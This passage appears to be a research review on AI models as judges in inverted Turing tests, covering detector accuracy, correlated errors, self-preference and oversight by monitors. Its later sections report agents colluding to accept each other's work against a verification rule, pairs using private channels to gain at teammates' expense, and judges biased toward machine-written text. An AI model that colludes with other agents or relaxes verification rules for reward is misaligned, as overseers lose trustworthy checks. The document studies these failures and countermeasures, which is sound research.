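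If the ELIZA figure comes from the version that read only the witness's words, GPTZero got 36 of the 61 ELIZA pairs right and 462 of the other 496, or 93%. Even if all 34 mistakes in that second group were on persona pairs, it would still have been right on at least 87% of the persona pairs.

Each approach could compensate for the other's errors. Using Opus 4.6's verdicts on the ELIZA pairs and GPTZero's on all the others would give a combined accuracy of about 94%. A real judge wouldn't know beforehand which pairs included ELIZA, although a conversation with ELIZA is usually easy to recognise. Hager and colleagues propose testing combinations but haven't reported any results.

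Statistical detection does not guarantee success either. DetectGPT, an open-source program that uses the curvature idea, scored 46.32%, no better than guessing. A similar method had reached 69% in 2024, with different witnesses and a threshold fitted to the data. GPTZero's success at this task must therefore depend on more than the general principle that machines write probable text. Its training on the output of popular language models seems the most likely explanation.

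### A good judge without a theory of mind

GPTZero looks like a real example of the mindless program French imagined. It compares text with patterns it has learned, and it does better than both human judges and language models that can at least describe what people are like. Hager and colleagues argue that if a program can tell humans from machines this well without a model of minds, it is doubtful that the inverted test measures the ability to understand minds.

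That is right if passing the inverted test means being accurate, but Watt asked for a judge that succeeds and fails where people do. GPTZero recognises the persona witnesses, which fooled most human judges, and often misses ELIZA, which human judges identified in 77% of all the original games. It fails the second and third parts of Watt's condition, so it isn't the program French described, which was supposed to match people's successes and failures. GPTZero's results show that a judge can find the human without understanding minds, but not that such a judge would make human mistakes.

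The language models come closer to the human pattern because they also do well without the persona and badly with it. They fail Watt's test mostly because they are too accurate. According to Hager and colleagues, Watt allowed that a judge better than people might have a different kind of intelligence, one that discriminates better. GPTZero's lack of naive psychology is not a defect for someone who only wants to know which witness is human.

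### How far the scores can be trusted

Every language model that beat the human judges is newer than the witnesses it judged. These models may have been trained on text by GPT-4.5 or LLaMa and learned to recognise its style. Jones and Bergen also published their transcripts, so some judges may have trained on the games themselves. Being newer can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is also newer than the witnesses and scored only 47%. Still, the results don't show how well Opus 4.6 would recognise a witness of its own generation. An operator who wants to fool a judge will normally use the newest model available, which gives the advantage to the witness.

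The conversations aren't typical either, because the questioners knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to find out which. Hager and colleagues warn that the questions may have drawn out more evidence than an ordinary chat would. The size of this effect is uncertain, since most questioners made small talk and few tried anything hostile, but even small talk is different when both sides know it is a test.

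The single persona is a more serious limitation. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both played the same introverted 19-year-old, so the benchmark can't show whether a retired nurse or a chatty salesman would be harder to detect. Using one persona also makes it easier to learn to recognise the machines. To test this, Hager and colleagues repeatedly trained DistilBERT, a small and fairly old language model, on nine tenths of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. It scored 78.46%, about the same as Opus 4.6 without any training on the task. A method that used only word frequencies scored 47.04%, so a few favourite words aren't enough to identify the machines. The benchmark is therefore a fair test only of judges that haven't trained on it.

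Longer conversations did not reliably improve accuracy. When conversations were grouped by length, Opus 4.6's accuracy ranged from 59% to 86% across the groups, and GPTZero's from 79% to 100%. Some groups were small, and the groups differed in their mix of witnesses.

The company Locke Identity Networks sponsored part of the experiments and, judging by its name, may have a commercial interest in tools that tell people from machines. Other researchers can check much of the work because Hager and colleagues printed their prompt for the language models and let anyone download the conversations and submit verdicts. GPTZero's result is harder to check over time because its maker can change the product. Hager and colleagues withheld their detailed analysis of the judges' errors to keep developers from tuning models to these conversations.

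GPTZero had the best score, but it still got 59 of the 557 pairs wrong, each time labeling the person as the machine.

### Judges that listen

In speech, general-purpose models did much worse. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to judge from recorded dialogues whether one of the speakers was human. The models averaged 45.27% accuracy, compared with 72.84% for human listeners. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 62.79%.

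These numbers don't contradict the results of Inverse Turing Bench, because the tasks differ too much to compare. Here the judge hears one dialogue at a time, with no second witness. Only 142 of the 430 test dialogues are between two people. Another 144 are between a person and a speech system, and 144 are imitations of human dialogue made with text-to-speech programs. A judge that always said "machine" would be right 67% of the time, more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

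As with GPT-4o's verdicts on text, each judge's bias towards one answer matters a great deal. OpenAI's audio model recognised 96% of the human dialogues but only one of the 144 synthetic ones, while SeaLLMs-Audio recognised 11% of the human dialogues and most of the synthetic ones. If human and synthetic dialogues counted equally, the nine models would average about 49%, which is about chance, and the human listeners would score 72%.

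The evidence also differs in kind, because these machines were recognizable by their voices, which Turing's rules keep out of the game. Li and colleagues found that the systems' logic and memory were close to human level, but their rhythm was too regular, they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly, and their emotion was unconvincing. The people who talked to the machines were recording natural conversations on set topics, most lasting between 20 and 60 seconds, rather than interrogating them.

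Li and colleagues then trained a judge for the task, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that scored 41.63% before this training. The judge rates each dialogue on 18 features, such as rhythm, stress and excessive agreement, and a weighted sum of the ratings gives the verdict. It was right 96.05% of the time, including on 93% of the synthetic dialogues, although its training data included none of that type. The human and machine recordings came partly from different sources, so the judge might have learned to recognise the recordings rather than the speakers. To check this, Li and colleagues tested it on 192 dialogues from three other collections, including noisy telephone calls, and it was right on 97% of them.

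## Language models that ask the questions themselves

The transcript judges relied on questions that other people had asked. A language model can also ask the questions itself, as Turing's judge does, and this should be an advantage. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that a judge who can adapt the questions can also use a fixed list, so the best adaptive questioning is at least as good as the best fixed list.

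A judge that bases its questions on the witness's earlier answers can do much better than one that always asks the same question. Suppose people and machines claim to have one of ten jobs, each job equally often. A person can always answer a detailed question about their own job, a machine answers correctly half the time, and neither knows anything about the other nine jobs. A judge that always asks about plumbing asks about the witness's own job one time in ten, and can be right at most 52.5% of the time. A judge that first asks what the witness's job is, and then asks about that job, can be right 75% of the time.

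Schnell's result applies to a judge who asks the best possible questions and interprets the answers as well as possible. A live judge who asks poor questions can easily do worse than someone who reads a transcript with good questions.

### 238 interrogations

In *When machines judge humanness*, a 2025 preprint, seven language models acted as judges: ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2.1, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each put up to ten questions of its own to one hidden participant, either a person or another language model given minimal or structured instructions.

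In 238 tests, the judges identified an AI participant as AI three times. If half of the tests had an AI participant, the detection rate was 2.5%. On average, the judges rated the AI participants' probability of being human at 0.88 and the real people's at 0.78.

The ratings are too high, and they are also in the wrong order. They would match the true share of people only if 80% of the participants had been human, and the machines scored higher than the people. With equal numbers of people and machines, someone who used each rating as the chance of saying "human" would be right 45% of the time, and reversing those answers would make them right 55% of the time. So the judges did pick up a difference, though perhaps a slight one, and misread it, as Jones and Bergen's human judges did with GPT-4.5.

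Lack of time doesn't explain the result. The tests with human participants lasted 18.7 minutes on average, nearly four times as long as Jones and Bergen's standard games. The judges asked 1,714 questions, 72% of the number they were allowed, so they often stopped when they could have asked more. More conversation may not have helped. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o read transcripts, it was less accurate on the longer ones.

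### Questions that a machine can answer well

The most common themes of the judges' questions were emotions and feelings (14%), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's questions focused on mind and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's on abstraction and creativity, and ChatGPT 4.5's on social and emotional matters. The human participants rated the questions 6.84 out of 10 for relevance and 4.65 for difficulty.

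A sensible question can still fail to distinguish a person from a language model. If a judge asks about a time when the witness felt embarrassed, thousands of answers are acceptable and the judge can't check any of them. A model can easily make up a good one, while a real person may type "dunno, fell over at a wedding once". Memory questions about the witness's past have the same weakness. If the judge asks what the witness said earlier in the conversation, a model can answer from the transcript, which is part of its input.

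The judge then makes things worse by treating a warm, detailed answer as a sign of a human. Suppose 60% of people and 90% of machines answer a question about feelings this way. A judge who calls all of these witnesses human and the rest machines is right about 60% of the people and 10% of the machines, or 35% overall. Doing the opposite would make the judge right 65% of the time.

The judges' reasons suggest that they did look for warmth and character. They most often cited the authenticity of the witness's personality (26%) and the truth of the emotions (25%). Judges who can only read text cannot check whether an emotion is real, so in practice they check whether the witness describes it convincingly.

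People have other ideas about what to ask. *RealityTest* (2026) showed people in five language groups the end of an imagined conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Some would ask directly. Others would request something a machine might be unable to do, such as joining a video call, or try a jailbreak that demands a pancake recipe. Asking directly doesn't work if the machine lies, and Turing's rules exclude the video call. But a machine can fail to perform a requested action, whereas almost any fluent account of a feeling will pass.

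### A hundred people and a hundred machines

A judge that calls nearly every machine human may be unable to tell machines from people, or it may notice the difference and still say "human" because it requires too much evidence to say "machine". Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how human each witness seems, and says "human" whenever that impression is above a threshold. It also assumes that the impressions of people and of machines follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, written *d′*, and the position of the threshold is its bias.

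Take four imaginary judges who each question 100 people and 100 machines, one at a time.

| Judge | People called human | Machines called human | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "human" | 100 | 100 | 50% | unknown |
| Lenient | 90 | 60 | 65% | 1.0 |
| Lenient judge with a stricter pass mark | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.0 |
| Lenient and backwards | 80 | 98 | 41% | −1.2 |

The second judge catches only 40 machines, but its impressions contain useful information. With a stricter pass mark, it catches 70 machines and rejects 20 more people, which raises its overall accuracy by five points without changing its ability to tell people from machines.

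The fourth judge is also biased towards "human", but it tends to rate machines as more human than people, so a stricter pass mark would at first make it less accurate. If only 50 of the people cleared the mark, about 89 of the machines still would, and its accuracy would fall to 31%. No pass mark could raise its accuracy above 50%. The judges in *When machines judge humanness* resemble this one, since they gave high average ratings to both people and machines, with machines rated higher.

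The first judge's sensitivity is unknown because its pass mark may be so low that everyone passes. It could distinguish humans from machines well without this affecting its verdicts. There is some reason to think language models can make such distinctions. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that they can often recognise which family of models a conversation partner belongs to, although knowing that the partner is a model makes this easier.

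A bias towards answering "human" is sometimes reasonable. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and a detector that correctly classifies about 95% of each kind. It flags 95 AI essays and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the essays it flags are by AI. The detector is 95% accurate overall, but always answering "human" would be 99% accurate. If AI had written half the essays, 95% of those flagged by the same detector would be by AI. Assuming that the other party is a person may therefore be a good rule for a model in ordinary conversation, but it is useless in a test where half the witnesses are machines.

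### Thirty-six verdicts of "human"

A newer experiment used a language model judge that asks the questions itself. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* is a pilot study set in a fictional dating app, with interim results from 1 July 2026. Two parties take turns to ask and answer three questions each. Each then says whether the other was human or AI, explains why, and records how confident it is. A moderator relays the messages so that typing speed doesn't reveal who is human.

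| Judge | Partner | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 0 of 18 |
| AI | Human | 18 of 18 |
| Human | AI | 17 of 18 |

All 36 of the AI judges' verdicts were "human", so they were right for every person and wrong for every machine. The verdicts therefore give no information about who was human. The judges' confidence might, if it was higher for one kind of partner than for the other.

One AI judge was convinced that its AI partner was human because it took the partner's specific answers and their "Britishness" for genuine experience. A human judge caught an AI partner because it kept using full stops when the judge didn't, and seemed not to notice the tone of the conversation. A live judge can test for this failure to adapt by writing in an unusual way.

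Lancaster's 17 out of 18 is much better than the human judges did against persona prompts in Jones and Bergen's games, but the sample is small and consistent with a true rate from 73% to almost 100%. The score may also partly reflect a bias towards answering "AI". The researchers are still collecting the conversations between two people, which will show how often the human judges suspect one another of being AI. The AI verdicts come from only two models, each with three levels of prompting, so they are not 36 independent observations.

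### Why the best readers did better

In Hager and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 picked the human from a pair of transcripts more than 75% of the time, far better than any of these live judges. This may be because the seven judges of 2025 were older models. Claude Opus 4.1, which is closer to them in age, was right at most 60% of the time in the same benchmark.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, compared two generations of judges more directly, though not in live conversation. They collected answers from people and from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to questions about short stories of deception, irony and misunderstanding. A judge then saw one human answer and one AI answer, and had to pick out the human answer in some trials and the AI answer in others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged pairs that included their own answers, and more than 3,800 people also took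 part as judges. The table gives the judges' sensitivity, where 0 means that they could not tell the answers apart and a negative number means that they got them the wrong way round.

| Judge | AI answers by | Asked to find the AI | Asked to find the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

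GPT-4's results look contradictory because it tended to pick the longer answer, whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. GPT-4's answers were usually longer than people's, so this helped when the target was the AI and hurt when the target was the human. GPT-4 also favoured whichever answer came first. A forced choice stops a judge from calling everyone human, but other biases can evidently still affect its choice.

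GPT-5 associated dense punctuation and repetition with AI, and typing errors with people, and these signs did separate the two sources. The judge and the writer both changed between the two series, so the comparison can't prove that GPT-5 is the better judge, and each model may have had an advantage in reading its own kind of prose. The answers didn't become easier to separate, though. A simple statistical model that used features such as length and typing errors classified 98% correctly with GPT-4's answers and 93% with GPT-5's.

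This result also suggests that poor questions weren't the whole reason the live judges failed, at least with witnesses whose prompts don't tell them to disguise their style. Nobody chose the story questions to expose a machine, yet GPT-5 did well, because the evidence lay in how the answers were written. The questions in Hager and colleagues' transcripts were mostly small talk, and good readers still learned a lot from the exchanges. When a persona prompt prescribes slang and careless punctuation, the style of the answers reveals less, so the choice of questions should matter more.

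Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-5's explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. The match was closer for people, although they were worse at the task. So the personality and emotions that the live judges of 2025 cited may not have decided their verdicts.

The lack of a second witness probably matters as well. The closest evidence is that GPTZero did much better when it could compare two transcripts than when it had to label each one by itself. But the judges in *When machines judge humanness* rated machines above people, so even with a comparison, picking the higher-rated witness would probably have led them to choose the machine more often than not.

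None of these experiments varies one cause at a time while a machine asks the questions. To test the questions separately, researchers could have the same model judge two sets of transcripts with the same witnesses, one in which the model asked the questions and one in which a skilled person did. If the model did better on the second set, its questions would be the problem. If it did equally badly on both, the problem would be how it reads the answers. Giving the first set to a stronger judge would then show whether those transcripts contained evidence the model had missed.

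### Training and mixed panels

*When machines judge humanness* proposes giving the judges richer instructions, written with experts on cognition, and using committees of people and models. Practice alone may not help much. The students who read 50 transcripts each for Rathi and colleagues did not improve as they went along, but nobody told them which verdicts were wrong. However, Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answers when asked to find the AI, though not when asked to find the human.

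Majority voting can fail on a committee that mixes human and AI judges. If one of Lancaster's human judges had sat with two of its AI judges, the majority would have called every AI partner human, outvoting the person's 17 correct verdicts. The members could instead divide the work, with a person asking the questions and a program reading the answers. Hager and colleagues in effect measured this arrangement, and their best programs beat the human questioners.

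## When the machine judge and the machine player are alike or in league

A machine judge should be neutral between the two witnesses, but a language model may not be when one of them is also a language model. The two models may have learnt the same habits from much the same text. The judge may also favour writing that resembles its own, or somebody may have given it a reason to let the machine win. These problems can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others.

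### How the human loses his partner

In Turing's game, the judge and the human score when the verdict is right, and the machine scores when the verdict is wrong. But a program's score depends on what its training or instructions reward.

When the judge and the machine player share habits, the scoring doesn't change and the judge still aims for the right verdict, but it misreads some of the evidence in ways that help the player. Suppose every human answers a common-knowledge question correctly, while the machine gives one of three wrong answers 40% of the time. A judge who knows the right answer picks the witness who gives it, tosses a coin if both do, and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose the judge is wrong as often as the machine and picks whichever witness agrees with it, tossing a coin if both or neither do. If its mistakes are independent of the machine's, it is still right 59% of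 the time. If it is a copy of the machine and makes the same mistakes, it is right only 30% of the time, because whenever the two witnesses differ, the human seems wrong.

Favouritism adds a bonus to the judge's score. Say the judge gets one point for a right verdict and *b* points for picking the text it likes, which is the machine's, as the human's. It should then pick the other text only if it is more than ½ + *b*/2 sure that a human wrote it. With a bonus of 0.4 points, it has to be more than 70% sure.

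A judge cooperating with the machine gains when its verdict is wrong, so the human's efforts to be recognized count against him. An honest judge's accuracy can reach ½ + ½ · *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance, and a judge trying to be wrong can push it down to ½ − ½ · *d*. In the earlier example, where humans say "yes" 80% of the time and the machine 50%, the honest judge is right 65% of the time and the cooperating judge 35%. A human who gave answers no machine could give would lose every time. He would do better to answer like the machine, which would reduce the judge to guessing, but under Turing's rules he is supposed to do the opposite.

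If the judge shares the machine player's habits or favors its prose, the human in effect has two opponents, even though the judge isn't working against anyone. He has to overcome the judge's bias as well as the machine's imitation.

### Making the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller one, when both models were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random picks.

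Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, so it would presumably underrate a knowledgeable human too.

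Some leaderboards try to prevent bias by leaving the judge's own model out of the ranking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested whether that is enough, using nine judges and 39 models on difficult questions from 14 fields. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The similarity measure adjusts for accuracy, so this tendency isn't just due to good models resembling other good models.

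Newer judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, they calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*).

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Those three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. (The figure measures how much separate evidence the judges supply and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote would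 be.)

All three studies concern knowledge questions or the quality of responses. They make it plausible that a machine judge and a machine witness miss the same clues about who is human, but none tested this. GPT-4 did poorly at judging GPT-4 witnesses, but people misjudged the same kind of witness, so that result doesn't settle whether they do.

### Recognising and preferring machine prose

A judge may also prefer a text because it reads like something the judge would write. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. Each model was shown one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and had to choose the better one or, in a separate trial, identify its own. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. All three models also tended to prefer their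 own, most strongly when the other summary was by a person.

The models' choices depended heavily on the order of the two summaries. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries changed places, and GPT-4 reversed 25%, so Panickssery and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. It is harder to rule out that the models preferred their own summaries because those were better. Two models that each prefer their own summaries can't both be right about which are better, so some of the preference between models must be bias. That argument doesn't cover the human summaries, since no human author was judging in return, and the models may have written better ones.

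Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Recognition rose above 90% after 500 examples, and the models' preference for their own text rose linearly with it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or vowel counts, fell on the same line. This fits the idea that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers say the correlation doesn't prove it.

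Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, asked whether models prefer machine-written text in general. The models had to choose between two products that were really the same one, advertised once by a person and once by a language model. The researchers first reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, so that the language model writing the other one had the facts without the human's style. They did something similar with scientific papers and their abstracts, where they also asked the models to match the human version's length. Each pair appeared in both orders, and research assistants faced the same choices without knowing who had written what.

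The final version, published in PNAS in 2025, used five models as both writers and judges and added a third set of texts, about films. All five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them in 77–95% of comparisons, while human judges chose them only 36% of the time. The evidence of bias was weaker for the abstracts, because the human assistants in the 2024 version also preferred GPT-4's, choosing them 60% of the time. GPT-4 may just have written good abstracts.

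Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the published data to test whether each model had an extra preference for its *own* text. After allowing for differences in how much writers appeal to all judges and how much judges favour machine text, he found an own-model preference of 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data gave an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 3.4 points, so a large preference is unlikely, but a small one could have been missed.

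Other work that Żatuchin reviews also suggests that self-preference is smaller than it first seemed and depends heavily on style. Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Two studies covering ten models found no consistent ability among the models to recognise their own output.

A judge that prefers machine prose may still identify the human correctly. Laurito and colleagues asked which product to buy, and a judge could prefer the machine's description and still recognize that a machine wrote it. A judge's ability to recognize its own writing could even help the human player. All three of Panickssery and colleagues' models distinguished their own summaries most easily from those written by people, which is the distinction a judge in Turing's game needs to make. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was good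 at telling its own answers from human ones. The preference does harm when the judge treats good writing as a sign of a person, which could easily happen if its instructions mention authenticity or depth.

### When agents grade each other's work

A judge that resembles the player will cooperate with it only if the judge also gains something from helping. In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang studied how such cooperation arises. Two language-model agents each check a piece of code for bugs, send each other evidence, and then accept or reject each other's work. By rule, an agent may accept only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs run to thousands of characters, but a message can have only 200, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

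Two agents judge each other's work. Each earns 10 points when its own verdict is correct and another 10 when the other's is. The work is usually sound, so accepting it usually earns points. An episode counts as collusion if both agents accept. According to Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, Shi and colleagues found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents openly agreed to relax the rule, and sometimes one relaxed it without discussion.

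For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents that had already colluded twice, saved their histories, and restarted each pair with a single change. The collusion had begun with an open agreement in five of the Gemini pairs, four of the DeepSeek pairs and none of the GPT-6-Luna pairs. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
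|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

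Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. When one agent was replaced, joint acceptance fell to zero because the newcomer always followed the rule, but the old agent still accepted in 56–99% of its verdicts. While the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept as well. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of the 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

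This collusion was less serious than the word suggests. The agents broke a rule that they couldn't follow without losing points, and their verdicts were mostly correct. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. In a smaller trial, GPT-6-Luna agents had 60 opportunities to lie to an auditor to protect a partner and never did. Whether the collusion persists may also depend on the task. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped nearly ended the collusion, though this trial had only five pairs.

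### A private line between two agents

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, tested whether agents would collude without being rewarded for it. The agents worked as a team, for example by dividing up jobs among software engineers. The researchers gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting a use for it, and measured whether those two then did better at the others' expense. A language model also read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

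Across 19 models, the private channel raised the average collusion score by 0.51 points, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage over the rest of the team also rose, but by an amount that could easily be chance. Only two models' scores rose by at least one point, compared with 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward.

An increase of half a point is hard to interpret. On one of the three scales behind the score, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the sample message that Nakamura and colleagues print from an uninstructed pair, one agent suggests that the two avoid taking the same job. Some exploratory evidence points to real gains. GPT-4.1-mini's pairs gained a significant advantage in a longer trial of 50 runs, but the researchers had picked that model because it had already shown a large effect.

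To check the model judge, three people rated 36 of the transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. For each person in turn, the table compares that person's ratings and the judge's with the consensus of the other two people. A value of 1 means the transcripts were ranked identically, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

| Question about the transcript | Model judge | Held-out person |
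|---|---|---|
| Did collusion occur? | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Did agents try to tamper with decisions in other channels? | 0.424 | 0.662 |
| Did agents plan to persuade, deceive or manipulate others? | 0.573 | 0.528 |

None of the differences between the judge and the people is statistically significant, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a sizeable gap on the second question. A smaller judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower collusion scores to the same kind of conversation.

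The experiments by Cahyono and by Nakamura and colleagues show that a shared reward can lead agents to stop checking each other properly. But they included no human witness, and no agent gained from another's false verdict, so they leave open whether a machine judge would knowingly name the wrong witness to help a machine.

### Would a judge from another family help?

There is only weak evidence that using a judge from a different company restores independence. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from different companies already overlap heavily, and sharing a company adds only a few points. Hossain and colleagues found that strong judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three models from Google. Laurito and colleagues' models all favored GPT-4's product descriptions, so replacing GPT-4 as judge would not have helped the human authors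 much.

The benchmark of Hager and colleagues compares judges more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from rival companies, but the persona prompt reduced both to little better than guessing, while it hardly affected GPTZero. Using a different kind of judge seems to matter more than using one from a different company.

Hossain and colleagues found something similar when they combined strong and weak language models. The errors of a strong judge and a weak one had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different companies still did better alone, at 93.3%, because the small models' independence didn't make up for their much lower accuracy.

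A different kind of program can also make the same mistakes as a language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of program, at marking work against a list of criteria. The two types made correlated errors, and the language models also made nearly all of the errors that one decision model made confidently. So a replacement judge needs to be tested on the witnesses it will face.

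Changing the model is also a poor defence against cooperation. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion usually returned when a different model took over the vacant role, as long as the reward continued.

### Hidden identities

Turing's game already hides which witness is the machine. An organiser can also hide which model is playing and who made it, which helps if the judge reacts to names. When Panickssery and colleagues put false labels on summaries from two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each switched to preferring the summary labelled with its own name, but only on one set. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2.

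Hiding names can't stop a judge from favouring a style, and Laurito and colleagues' models showed their preference without any labels. Rewriting both texts in a common style would reduce this bias more. Żatuchin cites work by Chen and colleagues in which such rewriting cut self-preference by a third to a half. In a Turing test, however, it would also remove evidence of who wrote the text, and GPTZero's results suggest that much of the useful evidence is in the wording.

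To prevent cooperation, an organiser should worry more about memory than about names. In Cahyono's experiment, GPT-6-Luna agents that kept their memories accepted about 73% of their new partners' work, whether or not they were notified that the partner was new. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. Removing only part of the record often failed, so a judge should start each game with no record of earlier games.

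### Paying only for correct verdicts

Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts is meant to discourage it from cooperating with the machine player. If a correct verdict earns *r* points and helping the machine earns *b*, the judge should name the human only when its confidence in who is human exceeds ½ + *b*/(2*r*). If *b* is 0.4, raising *r* from 1 to 4 lowers that threshold from 70% to 55%. If *b* is larger than *r*, no amount of evidence makes naming the human worthwhile. The organiser therefore has to remove any gain from helping the machine or offer a larger reward for correct verdicts.

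Rewarding the judge for correct answers does not reduce shared mistakes, because the judge already aims to answer correctly. It could reduce favouritism if the judge can identify the machine's text but favours it anyway, but not if the judge's preference for that text distorts its assessment of who wrote it.

Cahyono's agents were already earning points for correct verdicts, and that reward led them to ignore the verification rule. Rewarding agents for being right may make them skip the checks that the organiser cares about. In a game with one witness, a judge could also earn many points by always saying "human" if most witnesses are people. Once a reward has taught the judge a bad habit, changing the reward may not be enough to correct it, as Cahyono's pairs showed after their reward stopped.

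### Checking a random sample

A random check can catch all three faults, because it compares verdicts with the truth and doesn't depend on knowing why the judge goes wrong. If the judge picks the wrong player as the machine in one game out of ten, 30 randomly chosen games will include at least one such mistake about 96% of the time. A hundred games are enough to estimate the judge's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model separately. Jones and Bergen's results support this, because their human judges' overall accuracy, which was close to chance, hid very different results against GPT-4.5 and ELIZA.

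The reviewers should check the verdicts against a record of which participants were human. Their own reading of the conversations isn't a reliable standard, as Rathi and colleagues' student readers showed. An experimenter has that record, but a website usually would have to verify some of its visitors by other means.

Review works better when it has consequences. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to collude and had a monitor read their private messages and post anything suspicious where the whole team could see it. The pairs' average advantage fell from 3.8 points to 0.4. In that setting, the monitor exposed the agents even though it was the same model, but it had clear instructions about what to look for and no reward for staying silent.

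A sample can show that a judge favours machines, but not why. The organiser could give the same transcripts to a copy of the judge with no memory of earlier games. If the errors disappear, the original judge's memory of those games is the likely cause. If they remain, a different kind of judge might show whether the transcripts contained evidence that the first one missed.

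## Several machines in one conversation: the Turing Game and TuringHotel

If one judge is biased, other judges might outvote it. Two recent experiments put people and machines into the same conversation and let several participants give a verdict. Neither combined the verdicts into a majority decision, but their results help show when a vote would improve or worsen the judgement.

### Two humans who must find each other

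The Turing Game is an online game for two humans and one chatbot. It launched publicly at the Ars Electronica Festival in September 2024, according to *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2024). The team's fuller results are in *ToM4AI 2025*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025).

All three players write in the same chat, identified by colours instead of names. There is no separate judge and no time limit. At any point, a human can accuse one of the other two players of being the machine, and can't take the accusation back. The game ends when both humans have accused someone, and they win only if both accused the machine. Nessler, Aichinger and Leitner, who presented the game at the festival, state the same rule as a win for the machine if it convinces at least one human that the other human is the machine.

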